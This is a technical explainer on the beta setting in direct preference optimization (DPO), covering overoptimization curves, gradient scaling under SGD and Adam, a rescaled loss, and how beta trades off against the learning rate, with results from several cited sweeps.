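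Researchers knew the pattern from RLHF before DPO existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in a synthetic setup because human judgments are expensive. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model replaced human judges and labelled the training data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimized a language model's answers against the proxy and tracked the gold model's score. Past a certain point, the gold score fell as the proxy score rose. DPO has no proxy to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that the same thing would happen.

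### Win rate against KL divergence in 2024

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using seven values of beta (given only in the paper's plots) at each size. They repeated this with two other losses, IPO and the SLiC hinge loss, for 63 combinations in all.

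Each run lasted one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs, or roughly 720 updates at a batch size of 128. The learning rate was 5e-7 throughout. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written summaries in the dataset.

For all three losses, the final win rate across runs rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. The low-beta runs scored best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence continued to rise. Their peak came at about 180 updates, soon after the learning rate reached its full value at 150.

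The smallest model did worst. At the same betas, it reached much higher KL divergence than the larger models, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and with IPO it overoptimized little or not at all.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

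R is the quality of the model, here the win rate, and d is the distance from the reference model. The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. (The paper calls b "beta", but it is unrelated to the beta in the DPO loss.) At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so a is the quality at that distance. The constant b sets how quickly further movement stops improving quality. The derivative is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), where quality peaks at b × d. The formula's value falls back to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

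This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the experiments support quality rising and then falling with distance, but not this equation in particular. The formula also gives a quality of zero at a distance of zero, where the model is still the SFT checkpoint and already wins some comparisons. The paper doesn't explain how the fit deals with this.

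The experiments used one training seed per combination. With 256 prompts, the standard error on a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, so the order of two neighbouring betas means little. The rise and fall in win rate is better supported, because it recurred across losses and model sizes and when the researchers trained the newer Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH conversations. The length penalty of Park and colleagues, which stops answers from getting longer, changed the curve for the 2.8-billion-parameter model but didn't remove the fall.

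For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly had much relationship with the win rate. A developer who watches only these usual training statistics could miss the decline in summary quality.

### Do newer curves show the same fall?

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They discuss which methods reach the highest quality, and they don't report a fall in DPO's quality at high KL divergence.

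For each beta, they kept only the learning rate that gave the best quality, so that the curves would show the upper limit of each method. This would make a fall in quality at low beta harder to see. If a low beta did badly at a learning rate of 1e-6 but well at 5e-7, only the good run would appear. Rafailov and colleagues used a single learning rate, so their curves include the failures.

The newer sweep gives indirect evidence that quality declines when beta is very low. The lowest beta that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried for DPO, 0.001, did not give the top result in any of their settings, even with the best learning rate in the grid. The model may have changed too much, or it may have changed too little, since Kruzhilov found that a very small beta can leave a model almost unchanged. These two problems need opposite fixes, and the win rate alone can't distinguish them.

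In the same study's plot of quality against the ratio of learning rate to beta, some runs got worse at unsuitable ratios, but the reference model gave DPO some protection. Methods that use a reference model were generally more stable and less prone to losing quality than methods based on odds.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested six betas for DPO on larger models, the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models. In the DPO runs on UltraFeedback with very large gaps between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, the 7-billion-parameter model's win probability fell after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through the single epoch of training.

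The rise and fall is the same here, but its link to beta is weaker. The researchers identify the failing runs by the size of the gap, not by beta. They also used learning rates of 5e-6 and 1e-5, which are 10 and 20 times Zephyr's at the same batch size, so the high learning rates may explain much of the decline.

### Why a low beta could lead to bad answers

Part of the explanation is that preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses to one prompt. The dataset contains only two pairs, both comparing the first response with the second, and each response is preferred once. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model does too. This holds even if the trained model gives each of them a tiny probability and the rest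 to the third response, which is not in the dataset.

A low beta magnifies small errors in the reward through the factor e^(reward/beta), which matters when the model overrates a bad response. For example, the reference model might give a bad response a probability of 1%, and training might overrate it by 0.2 compared with every other response. An error of 0.2 corresponds to annotators preferring the bad response 55% of the time.

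| Beta | Probability of the bad response at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% |

Rafailov and colleagues make a similar argument about individual tokens. Under one reading of DPO, the value of a partial response is a soft maximum over its possible continuations. The soft maximum is close to the average value when beta is large and close to the highest value when beta is small, so with a small beta a single overrated continuation can determine it.

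That argument is theoretical, and the researchers' own small-scale test gives it little support. They trained a simple recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step, gave it a single preference between two paths, and tried betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The network moved a substantial share of its probability to paths outside the data at all three betas, and they describe the trends as consistent across them. The test shows that DPO can drift towards unseen responses, but not that a lower beta makes it drift more.

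Huang et al. (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. They replace it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, a one-line change to the DPO loss. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. A response that becomes 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 under the first measure and 1,000 under the second, before averaging. If they are right, raising beta will reduce the damage from overrated responses but won't reliably prevent it.

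### Falling probability of both responses

The DPO loss allows the chosen response to become less likely along with the rejected one. This can be expected, although people sometimes take it as a sign that a run has become unstable.

Developers often fine-tune the SFT checkpoint on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble what the reference model would write. In that case, the average change in their log-probability is approximately

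average of log(trained probability / reference probability) ≈ −KL(reference model ‖ trained model)

KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero and can only fall below it as the trained model moves away from the reference model. This version of KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's, but it still measures how far apart the two models are. The approximation is looser for recipes like Zephyr's, which used different data for SFT and DPO.

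Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this quantity and found that the win rate again rose and then fell as the chosen responses became less likely. Some drop in the probability of these responses therefore accompanies improvement, and only a large drop is a warning. Shi and colleagues similarly found that models that kept the chosen responses highly likely remembered factual patterns better, while models that made them slightly less likely gave more varied output and better answers to new prompts.

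The chosen log-probability should fall further in DPO runs at a lower beta, because these runs usually end further from the reference model. But neither study reports the size of the fall at each beta.

*3D-Properties* (2024) suggests that the source of the responses matters too. Training was most stable, and test scores highest, when the model being trained had written both the chosen and the rejected responses. The common practice of pairing a reference solution from a mathematics dataset with the model's own wrong answer was harmful. The researchers also gave the two responses separate betas, and setting the rejected response's beta to 0.01 gave better mathematics results than ordinary DPO. They suspect that an even lower value would make training resemble SFT on the chosen responses, and so generalize less well. Lowering only the rejected response's beta reduces the pressure to make that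 response less likely, so it is not the same as lowering the single beta in ordinary DPO.

### Broken text and confident errors

A model that has moved too far from the reference model can concentrate its probability on a few continuations, which produces repetition, or spread it over too many, which produces random text. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes research on the first failure, known as the squeezing effect, in which DPO lowers the probability of every response except the one the model is already most confident about.

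Shi and colleagues measured the total probability and entropy of the ten most likely next tokens at each step. Entropy is high when the ten are about equally likely, and it normally rises as the chosen responses lose probability. If it starts to fall again, other tokens are overtaking those in the chosen responses. If the total probability of the ten tokens falls, the model is more likely to pick something odd, such as a word in another language. The researchers report that both signs predicted declining win rates, which makes the signs more useful than the loss.

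Few experiments compare such failures at several betas. *Antislop* compared four betas, but its preference pairs concentrated the whole preference on one token. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports broken text observed directly in a collapsed 70-billion-parameter model, but only from one failed run at a high learning rate.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested ordinary DPO on 22,267 queries at three betas from 0.20 down to 0.05. As beta fell, confident hallucinations (false answers given with high confidence) rose from 1,595 to 1,701, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.370 to 0.389.

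Confident hallucinations increased steadily as beta fell, as expected, but the change was small, from 7.2% to 7.6% of queries when beta was cut to a quarter of its value. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25 points, so the rise is about twice the error. The paper also proposes a method that it describes as unaffected by beta, so its authors have a reason to stress how sensitive ordinary DPO is to beta.

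Much of the advice against low betas comes without any measurements. For example, a table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls 0.01 "very aggressive" and recommends it only when the data is extremely clean and the goal is a large change in behavior. It labels 0.1 as standard and 0.5 as very conservative, for safety training that must not damage other abilities, but the table includes no results to support these labels. The chat sweeps contradict the advice on 0.01, because betas of 0.01 and below repeatedly scored best on UltraFeedback, whose GPT-4 ratings contain errors.

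The guide also recommends a higher beta, 0.2, for noisy data. Kruzhilov's derivation seems to imply the reverse, since noisier preferences correspond to a lower beta when the KL penalty stays the same. Both can be right, because a developer who distrusts the data may want a stronger KL penalty, and beta rises if the penalty grows faster than the noise.

### Variation between seeds

If low betas make training unstable, repeated runs should differ more at a low beta than at a high one. Nobody appears to have measured this for chat quality. Rafailov and colleagues state that they did not repeat runs with different seeds because they had limited computing and money, and tested more settings instead.

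They repeated their small tree experiment three more times at a beta of 0.1. The path probabilities varied from run to run, which they attribute to many solutions satisfying the DPO loss equally well. Because they repeated it at only one beta, we can't tell whether the results vary more at lower values.

Kruzhilov repeated most runs with different seeds, but measured KL divergence, margins and likelihoods, not the quality of the answers. The success or failure of a single low-beta run may therefore be due to its random seed.

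### Is beta the cause, or the learning rate and the length of the run?

Some failures blamed on low betas may come from training too fast or for too long. At a beta of 0.1, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to half its starting value when its margin reaches about 11, but at a beta of 0.01 the margin has to reach about 110. With the lower beta, each pair keeps pushing the model almost as hard as it did at the start for much longer, so the learning rate and the number of updates largely decide where the model ends up.

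How low beta can be set seems to depend on the length of training and the learning rate. The low-beta runs of Rafailov and colleagues gave better results a quarter of the way through the epoch than at the end. A 70-billion-parameter model collapsed at a beta of 0.05 with a very high learning rate, but the best chat runs of Gorbatovski and colleagues used much lower betas with learning rates of at most 1e-6.

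There is also evidence that beta can be set too low even when the learning rate is ordinary and the rest of the recipe is fixed. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-7, the same as Zephyr's, and gave every run the same number of updates. Beta was the only training setting that differed between runs of the same model and loss, and the runs that moved furthest from the reference model still ended up worse.

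Their results don't show whether a lower learning rate would have prevented the drop in quality in those runs, because they tried only one learning rate. But they fit the same formula both to the final models and to a larger set that included checkpoints from partway through training. The formula depends only on distance from the reference model, not on beta or training time. If quality depends mostly on that distance, then a low beta and a long run both lower quality by moving the model too far from the reference, and reducing either the learning rate or the number of updates could bring quality back to its peak.

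Evaluating early checkpoints is an easy way to check whether beta is too low. If a low-beta model scored better a quarter of the way through training than at the end, the run was too long for that beta. If every checkpoint is worse than the SFT checkpoint, the learning rate may be too high, the pairs may be faulty, or the beta may be too low for any practical length of run.

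## Why does changing beta also change the effective learning rate?

Beta multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss, so it also multiplies the gradient. With plain gradient descent, halving beta has the same effect on the first update as halving the learning rate. A sweep over beta alone therefore also changes how fast the models learn.

### The gradient of the loss

Since sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the DPO loss can also be written as

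loss = log(1 + e^(−beta × margin))

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

d(loss)/d(margin) = −beta × e^(−beta × margin) / (1 + e^(−beta × margin))

The fraction equals sigmoid(−beta × margin), so

d(loss)/d(margin) = −beta × sigmoid(−beta × margin)

The minus sign means that raising the margin lowers the loss. Qu and colleagues call the sigmoid weight the learning signal. It starts at one half, so the gradient before the first update is −beta/2.

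By the chain rule, the gradient for each model parameter is the expression above times the rate at which the margin changes with that parameter. Every run starts from the same model, so at the start of training this rate is the same in every run and the whole gradient is proportional to beta.

The table gives the size of the gradient, or the push on the margin, at different stages of training.

| Beta | Push at margin 0 | Push at margin 10 | Push at margin 50 | Push at margin 100 |
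|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0048 | 0.0038 | 0.0027 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 0.000005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

A larger beta makes the gradient on the margin larger at first, but the gradient shrinks faster as the margin grows. With a beta of 0.1, the gradient starts out ten times as large as with 0.01. The two are equal at a margin of about 31, and beyond that the lower beta gives the larger gradient.

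### Conservative or aggressive?

Researchers describe a large beta in opposite ways. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) call beta the intensity of the KL penalty, which implies that a large beta is conservative. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) write that a large beta amplifies the margin and can lead to "overly aggressive updates".

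Ji and colleagues describe the optimum, where a large beta means a small margin, while Feng and Yang describe the updates, which start out larger when beta is larger. Feng and Yang also write the loss without the reference model, so beta in their formula doesn't keep the trained model near the starting model.

Their evidence for aggressive updates is weak. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, using the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. Accuracy was 89.72% at a beta of 0.1, 89.75% at 0.2 and 89.69% at 0.5. The best and worst results differ by about 24 of 40,430 question pairs, and they ran each setting only once.

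Ji and colleagues tested the two roles of beta separately in their own method, EXO, which has one setting that divides the reward and another that multiplies the log ratio between the trained model and the SFT checkpoint, as beta does in DPO. In theory, only the product of the two settings affects the best model. They kept the product at 0.05 and tried four combinations. According to a reward model, the trained model beat the SFT checkpoint 87.1% of the time when the multiplier was 0.05 and 84.1% when it was 1.

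GPT-4's win rates against the dataset's chosen responses varied more, from 52% to 60%, but GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per combination. The standard error on each rate is about 5 points, so these differences may be noise. The experiment suggests that theoretically equivalent settings can train differently, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in DPO.

### A sweep with plain gradient descent

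Kruzhilov measured the effect directly in a single-author preprint from August 2026. The main experiment used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. SGD does not correct for the size of the gradient, so the effect of beta is easy to see.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with LoRA on 36,299 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, Nvidia's dataset of human judgments. Each run lasted six epochs, or 9,078 updates, with a peak learning rate of 2e-4 and batches of 24. This learning rate is 400 times Zephyr's, but the two aren't comparable because SGD and Adam use it so differently.

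Quadrupling beta from 0.0005 to 0.002 quadrupled the average size of the first gradients, from 0.0000041 to 0.0000164. Across all four betas in the main experiment, from 0.0005 to 0.01, the ratio of gradient size to beta was constant to within about 2%.

KL divergence from the reference model after training was 0.04 per token at a beta of 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, averaged over five seeds. If beta controlled only the distance from the reference model, the lowest value should have produced the highest divergence. The variation between seeds was tiny compared with the gap between the results at 0.002 and 0.01. A divergence of 0.83 per token is large. It means the tokens the trained model wrote were typically about 2.3 times as likely under that model as under the reference model.

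Kruzhilov then extended the sweep to 14 betas, from 0.0005 to 0.3, with one to five seeds each. KL divergence peaked at about 1.0 per token at betas of 0.0025 and 0.003, and fell to 0.01 at a beta of 0.3. The sweep didn't include the usual default of 0.1, but KL divergence was 0.07 at a beta of 0.075 and 0.02 at 0.2, so the default would have barely moved the model in this setup.

### When does the push become too small to matter?

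Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops when the push falls below a small number, tau. Tau stands for everything that ends learning in practice, including noise between batches, the falling learning rate and the limited number of updates. The margin at which training stops then satisfies

beta × sigmoid(−beta × margin) = tau

Since sigmoid(−z) = 1 / (1 + e^z), this rearranges to e^(beta × margin) = beta/tau − 1. Taking logarithms gives

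stopping margin = (1/beta) × log(beta/tau − 1)

The push is strongest at the start, when it equals beta/2. If beta is below 2 × tau, the push is too weak from the first update, and the model learns nothing. Just above that point, raising beta strengthens the push and increases the stopping margin. At much higher betas, the logarithm grows proportionally more slowly than 1/beta shrinks, so the stopping margin falls.

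The stopping margin peaks where its derivative is zero. With v = beta/tau − 1, this condition becomes log v = 1 + 1/v, which holds when v is about 3.59. The peak is therefore at a beta of about 4.6 × tau.

For this sweep, tau was about 0.0006, so the model predicts no learning below a beta of 0.0012 and a peak near 0.0028. The stopping margins for three betas are:

- At a beta of 0.002, beta/tau − 1 is 2.33. Its logarithm is 0.85, and dividing by 0.002 gives a stopping margin of about 424.
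- At 0.01, the logarithm of 15.7 is 2.75, which gives a stopping margin of about 275.
- At 0.1, the logarithm of 165.7 is 5.11, which gives a stopping margin of about 51.

The initial gradient is 50 times as large with a beta of 0.1 as with 0.002, but training stops at a margin about one eighth as large. The next table compares the predictions with the average margins on held-out pairs.

| Beta | Predicted stopping margin | Measured average margin | Measured KL divergence per token |
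|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | None | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | None | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 51 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The predicted margins are about two to four times too large. Kruzhilov's formula describes training on a single pair until learning stops, while the measurements average over about 1,900 pairs that the model never trained on. The formula is more accurate about the ratio between margins. It predicts a margin 1.5 times as large at 0.002 as at 0.01, and the measured ratio is 1.6.

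This agreement is not an independent test, because Kruzhilov estimated tau from the position of the peak in the same sweep. Fitting the whole curve gave a similar tau, 0.00064, but used the same runs. In the derivation, tau is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 should move the peak to a lower beta, about 0.0011. Kruzhilov ran SGD at 5e-4, 2.5 times the original rate, but tried only three widely spaced betas, too few to locate the peak.

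### Does the model really learn nothing at a very low beta?

At a beta of 0.001, the model moved further from the reference model than at 0.02, where the KL divergence was 0.29. The measurements therefore don't support the idea that the model learns nothing in a range of beta values that includes 0.001.

A simpler explanation is that these runs learned slowly and ran out of updates. Early in training, each SGD update raises a batch's average margin by about

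learning rate × (beta/2) × G²

where G measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in the parameters. Kruzhilov's estimate of G at the start was about 250, and the learning rates over all 9,078 updates add up to about 0.91. The total gain in margin should then be about 28,000 × beta, which is 14 at a beta of 0.0005 and 28 at 0.001. The measured margins were 16 and 28.

The close match may be partly luck, because G is a rough estimate and grew during the runs where Kruzhilov tracked it. But the match suggests that a very low beta slowed training in these runs without stopping it. More epochs would probably have moved the models further and shifted the peak to a lower beta. So the study's best-known result, a peak at a beta of 0.002 to 0.003, applies to one learning rate and one length of training.

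The sweep also measured distance, not quality, so the peak doesn't show which beta gave the best answers. All the models in the paper had 2.7 to 4 billion parameters and were trained with LoRA, and results may differ for larger models or full fine-tuning.

### Why Adam hides most of the effect

Most DPO recipes use Adam or AdamW, which divide the average gradient by the root of the average squared gradient. If a change in beta doubles every gradient, both quantities double, so the changes cancel. RMSprop, the optimizer in the original DPO paper, divides by the same kind of average, so the cancellation applies there too.

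The cancellation is incomplete because Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If h is the gradient without its factor of beta, the update is

learning rate × average of h / (square root of average h² + epsilon/beta)

PyTorch, the library behind most of these experiments, sets epsilon to 1e-8 by default. At ordinary betas, epsilon/beta is so small that beta has almost no effect on the result of the formula. Two AdamW runs at betas of 0.01 and 0.1 therefore start with updates of nearly the same size, although their gradients differ tenfold.

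Adam cancels only the constant factor of beta in the gradient. The sigmoid still differs between pairs and changes as the margins grow, so a high beta reduces the influence of pairs that the language model already ranks correctly. In Kruzhilov's model of training with Adam, the stopping margin is proportional to 1/beta and has no peak, so a lower beta moves the language model further, as the textbook reading suggests.

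Kruzhilov's Adam runs on HelpSteer3 fit this. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the model learned the preferences more aggressively at a beta of 0.002 than at 0.015, the two positive values tested. These runs used a rescaled loss, but dividing the loss by a constant makes almost no difference under Adam.

### Where the effect returns

Beta affects the effective learning rate again when it is small enough for epsilon/beta to matter. Kruzhilov estimated the beta at which Adam's updates shrink to half their normal size. At the start of training, it was about 6.5e-7 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1e-5 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH. Both thresholds fell during training as the gradients grew. Updates are 10% smaller than normal at nine times the threshold, which is about 0.0001 even for Mamba-2, well below the 0.003 that performed best in one of the chat sweeps.

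A larger epsilon or strong gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, raises the threshold. With an epsilon of 1e-6, Mamba-2's updates at the start of training would already be 10% smaller at a beta of 0.01. Developers who see slow learning at a beta this low should check epsilon before blaming beta.

Kruzhilov tested extremely low betas by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with AdamW for six epochs, at a learning rate of 5e-7 and with five seeds per setting. At betas of 1e-8, 7e-7 and 1e-6, the loss stayed near its starting value of 0.693 and the KL divergence near zero. At a beta of 0.001, the model clearly learned. Mamba-2 showed the same pattern on HH.

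The threshold explains only part of this result. At a beta of 1e-6, it implies that the first updates were about 60% of their normal size, which shouldn't have kept the KL divergence near zero for six epochs. The mismatch may arise because the estimate uses an average over 33 million trainable parameters. Many of them probably have much smaller gradients than the average, so epsilon would shrink their updates more.

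The result has little direct relevance to ordinary recipes, since a beta of 1e-6 is 3,000 times lower than 0.003. Kruzhilov didn't run a dense AdamW sweep between 0.001 and 0.1, the range most developers consider. The peak at an intermediate beta is therefore a finding about SGD, and there is no evidence yet of a similar peak under AdamW at the betas people use.

### Why loss values can't be compared across betas

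The loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin, so a developer who lowers beta and raises the learning rate to compensate can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with SGD in two runs with different betas but the same product of learning rate and beta. The table gives averages over four seeds after six epochs.

| Measure | Beta 0.01, learning rate 1e-3 | Beta 0.02, learning rate 5e-4 |
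|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, share of prompts with every instruction followed | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The losses were practically identical, but the run with the lower beta had moved about three times as far from the reference model, and its win rate was 14 points lower. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct instead of GPT-4, so these win rates aren't comparable with those in the chat sweeps. The run with the lower beta also scored lower on IFEval, which doesn't depend on a judge, but by much less.

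Both runs raise the margin at the same speed at first, so the product of beta and the margin grows faster in the run with the higher beta, and its loss falls faster. After half an epoch, its loss was 0.566, against 0.573 for the other run. But its gradient also shrinks sooner, which lets the other run catch up. Both runs end with a similar product, so their losses match, and the run with half the beta has about twice the margin.

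The same thing happened on HelpSteer3 with betas of 0.05 and 0.1, where the held-out losses never differed by more than 0.003 but the KL divergence differed about tenfold. On HH the held-out losses matched less closely, differing by up to 0.03, so equal products don't guarantee equal losses. In each case the run with the lower beta moved further from the reference model. This helps explain why choosing settings by held-out loss worked so badly for Mahadik and colleagues.

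At a low beta, the loss may barely fall even when training is working. For example, at a beta of 0.001, a margin of 100 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.644. A developer who expects the same loss curve as at a beta of 0.1 might stop a successful run.

### What the rescaled loss changes

Kruzhilov proposes subtracting the starting loss and dividing by beta:

rescaled loss = (DPO loss − log 2) / beta

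Subtracting a constant from the loss and dividing it by beta makes the gradient with respect to the margin −sigmoid(−beta × margin), which starts at −1/2 for every beta. Beta still determines how large the margin must be before the gradient fades, but it no longer affects the gradient's initial size. Neither change to the loss moves its minimum, so the best model for any given beta stays the same.

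The rescaled loss also distinguishes runs that have the same ordinary DPO loss. For example, a margin of 10 at a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 give the same ordinary loss, but their rescaled losses are −3.8 and −38. As beta approaches zero, the rescaled loss approaches −margin/2, whose gradient with respect to the margin doesn't shrink as the margin grows. Kruzhilov also trained with this limiting loss and found it less stable than any run with a positive beta.

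Switching to the rescaled loss doesn't by itself produce a better model. With SGD, multiplying the old learning rate by beta should give the same updates as before. Kruzhilov compared the two losses on HelpSteer3 in eight pairs of runs at a beta of 0.01. The length-controlled win rate was 54.7% with ordinary DPO and 55.5% with the rescaled loss, and the difference was well within the variation between seeds. With Adam, the updates barely change even if the learning rate stays the same, so for most developers the benefit is a loss curve that is easier to read.

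A lower rescaled loss doesn't mean a better model, though. Kruzhilov repeated the UltraFeedback comparison with the rescaled loss, and the run at a beta of 0.01 reached a training loss about twice as far below zero as the run at 0.02, but its length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, against 63.4% at 0.02. The rescaled loss measures how much the margin has grown, and the extra growth at 0.01 had made the answers worse.

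## Which learning rate and how many epochs suit a given beta?

Beta sets how large the margin on a preference pair must grow before the pair loses its influence on training. The learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the margin can grow before training ends. Whether a beta is too high or too low therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

The simplest rule would be to keep the ratio of learning rate to beta constant, so a developer who halves beta also halves the learning rate. This makes some sense because, under Adam, raising the learning rate and lowering beta both tend to move the model further from the reference model, and both raise the ratio.

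### Does the ratio of learning rate to beta predict quality?

Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against the ratio of learning rate to beta, using the runs from their chat grids on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They report that, for each of the eight methods they tested, the win rate depended on the ratio in much the same way at both sizes, apart from small shifts along the ratio axis. A ratio that works on a small model may therefore be a reasonable first guess for a larger model of the same family.

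The plot is weak evidence that the learning rate and beta can offset each other, though. The DPO learning rates in those grids differed only by a factor of two, while the betas covered a 100-fold range, so a plot of quality against 1/beta would have looked almost the same. A real test needs runs with the same ratio of learning rate to beta but very different learning rates.

The table lists the best-performing settings from each of the group's six experiments, along with their ratios, as another check on the rule.

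| Model and task | Best learning rate | Best beta | Learning rate / beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1e-6 | 0.003 | 3.3e-4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 1e-6 | 0.01 | 1e-4 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 3e-7 | 0.005 | 6e-5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 7e-7 | 0.05 | 1.4e-5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 3e-7 | 0.05 | 6e-6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 5e-6 |

The best ratio of learning rate to beta (last column) varies 67-fold across tasks, so these results don't support scaling the learning rate in proportion to beta. The best beta varies only 33-fold, so it carries over between tasks better than the ratio does. The true best ratios may differ somewhat, because four of the six winning learning rates were at one end of the range tested.

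The ratio of learning rate to beta is more useful within a single recipe. The three winning chat settings have ratios between 6e-5 and 3.3e-4. Pan and colleagues' best settings for two base models on the same preference data fall inside that range, at 1.6e-4 and 2e-4. A ratio of around 1e-4 is therefore a sensible starting point for a base model trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Llama 3's settings also give 1e-4, but the match is hard to interpret because Llama 3 used an extra loss term and its number of updates is unknown.

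### Why a constant ratio can't be the whole rule

A simplified model of training on one pair shows what the ratio leaves out. The model uses Kruzhilov's rescaled loss, in which the push on the margin is sigmoid(−beta × margin), and assumes that the margin grows at a speed proportional to the push times the learning rate. Let S be the margin the run would reach if the push kept its initial strength. S is proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates.

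The initial push is one half, so over a run that lasts from time 0 to time 1 the margin grows according to

d(margin)/dt = 2 × S × sigmoid(−beta × margin)

Solving this equation gives the final margin:

beta × margin + e^(beta × margin) − 1 = 2 × beta × S

The next table gives the solution for three betas and three learning rates, assuming that S is 100 at a learning rate of 1e-6.

| Beta | Margin at 1e-7 | Margin at 1e-6 | Margin at 1e-5 |
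|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 98 | 792 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 79 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 29 | 53 |

The three runs on the diagonal from top left to bottom right have the same ratio, 1e-4. Their margins are 10, 79 and 53, so equal ratios don't lead to equal distances from the reference model.

At the lowest learning rate, beta has little effect because training ends before any pair has lost much influence. At the highest learning rate, reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the margin 15 times as large. Lowering beta can only keep pairs from losing influence, so it can't raise the margin above S. If a run is too short or its learning rate is too low to reach a useful margin, changing beta won't help.

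In real training, thousands of pairs share the same parameters, and Adam partly makes up for shrinking gradients by taking larger steps relative to their size. The numbers in the table are therefore only illustrative, but a grid with a wider range of learning rates can test the pattern.

### Evidence from a molecular-design grid

Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran such a grid on a drug design task in *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*. They trained a language model to edit a molecule, written as a string of characters, so that its predicted properties improve while its core structure stays recognizable. The two molecules in each preference pair share a core, and the chosen one has better predicted properties.

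The researchers tried four learning rates from 5e-7 to 1e-5 with betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They tested each model on five tasks that required improving several properties at once. The success rate is the share of test molecules for which at least one of the model's suggestions met every target. Similarity is the number of structural features the new molecule shares with the original, divided by the number found in either, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

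The hardest task required better scores on four properties, including drug-likeness and the ability to cross the blood–brain barrier. The table gives the success rate, with similarity in brackets.

| Learning rate | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.3 | Beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 82.0% (0.27) | 72.6% (0.32) | 72.2% (0.34) |
| 5e-6 | 74.4% (0.35) | 66.4% (0.39) | 64.6% (0.39) |
| 1e-6 | 55.2% (0.47) | 54.4% (0.48) | 53.6% (0.48) |
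| 5e-7 | 53.2% (0.49) | 52.6% (0.49) | 51.2% (0.49) |

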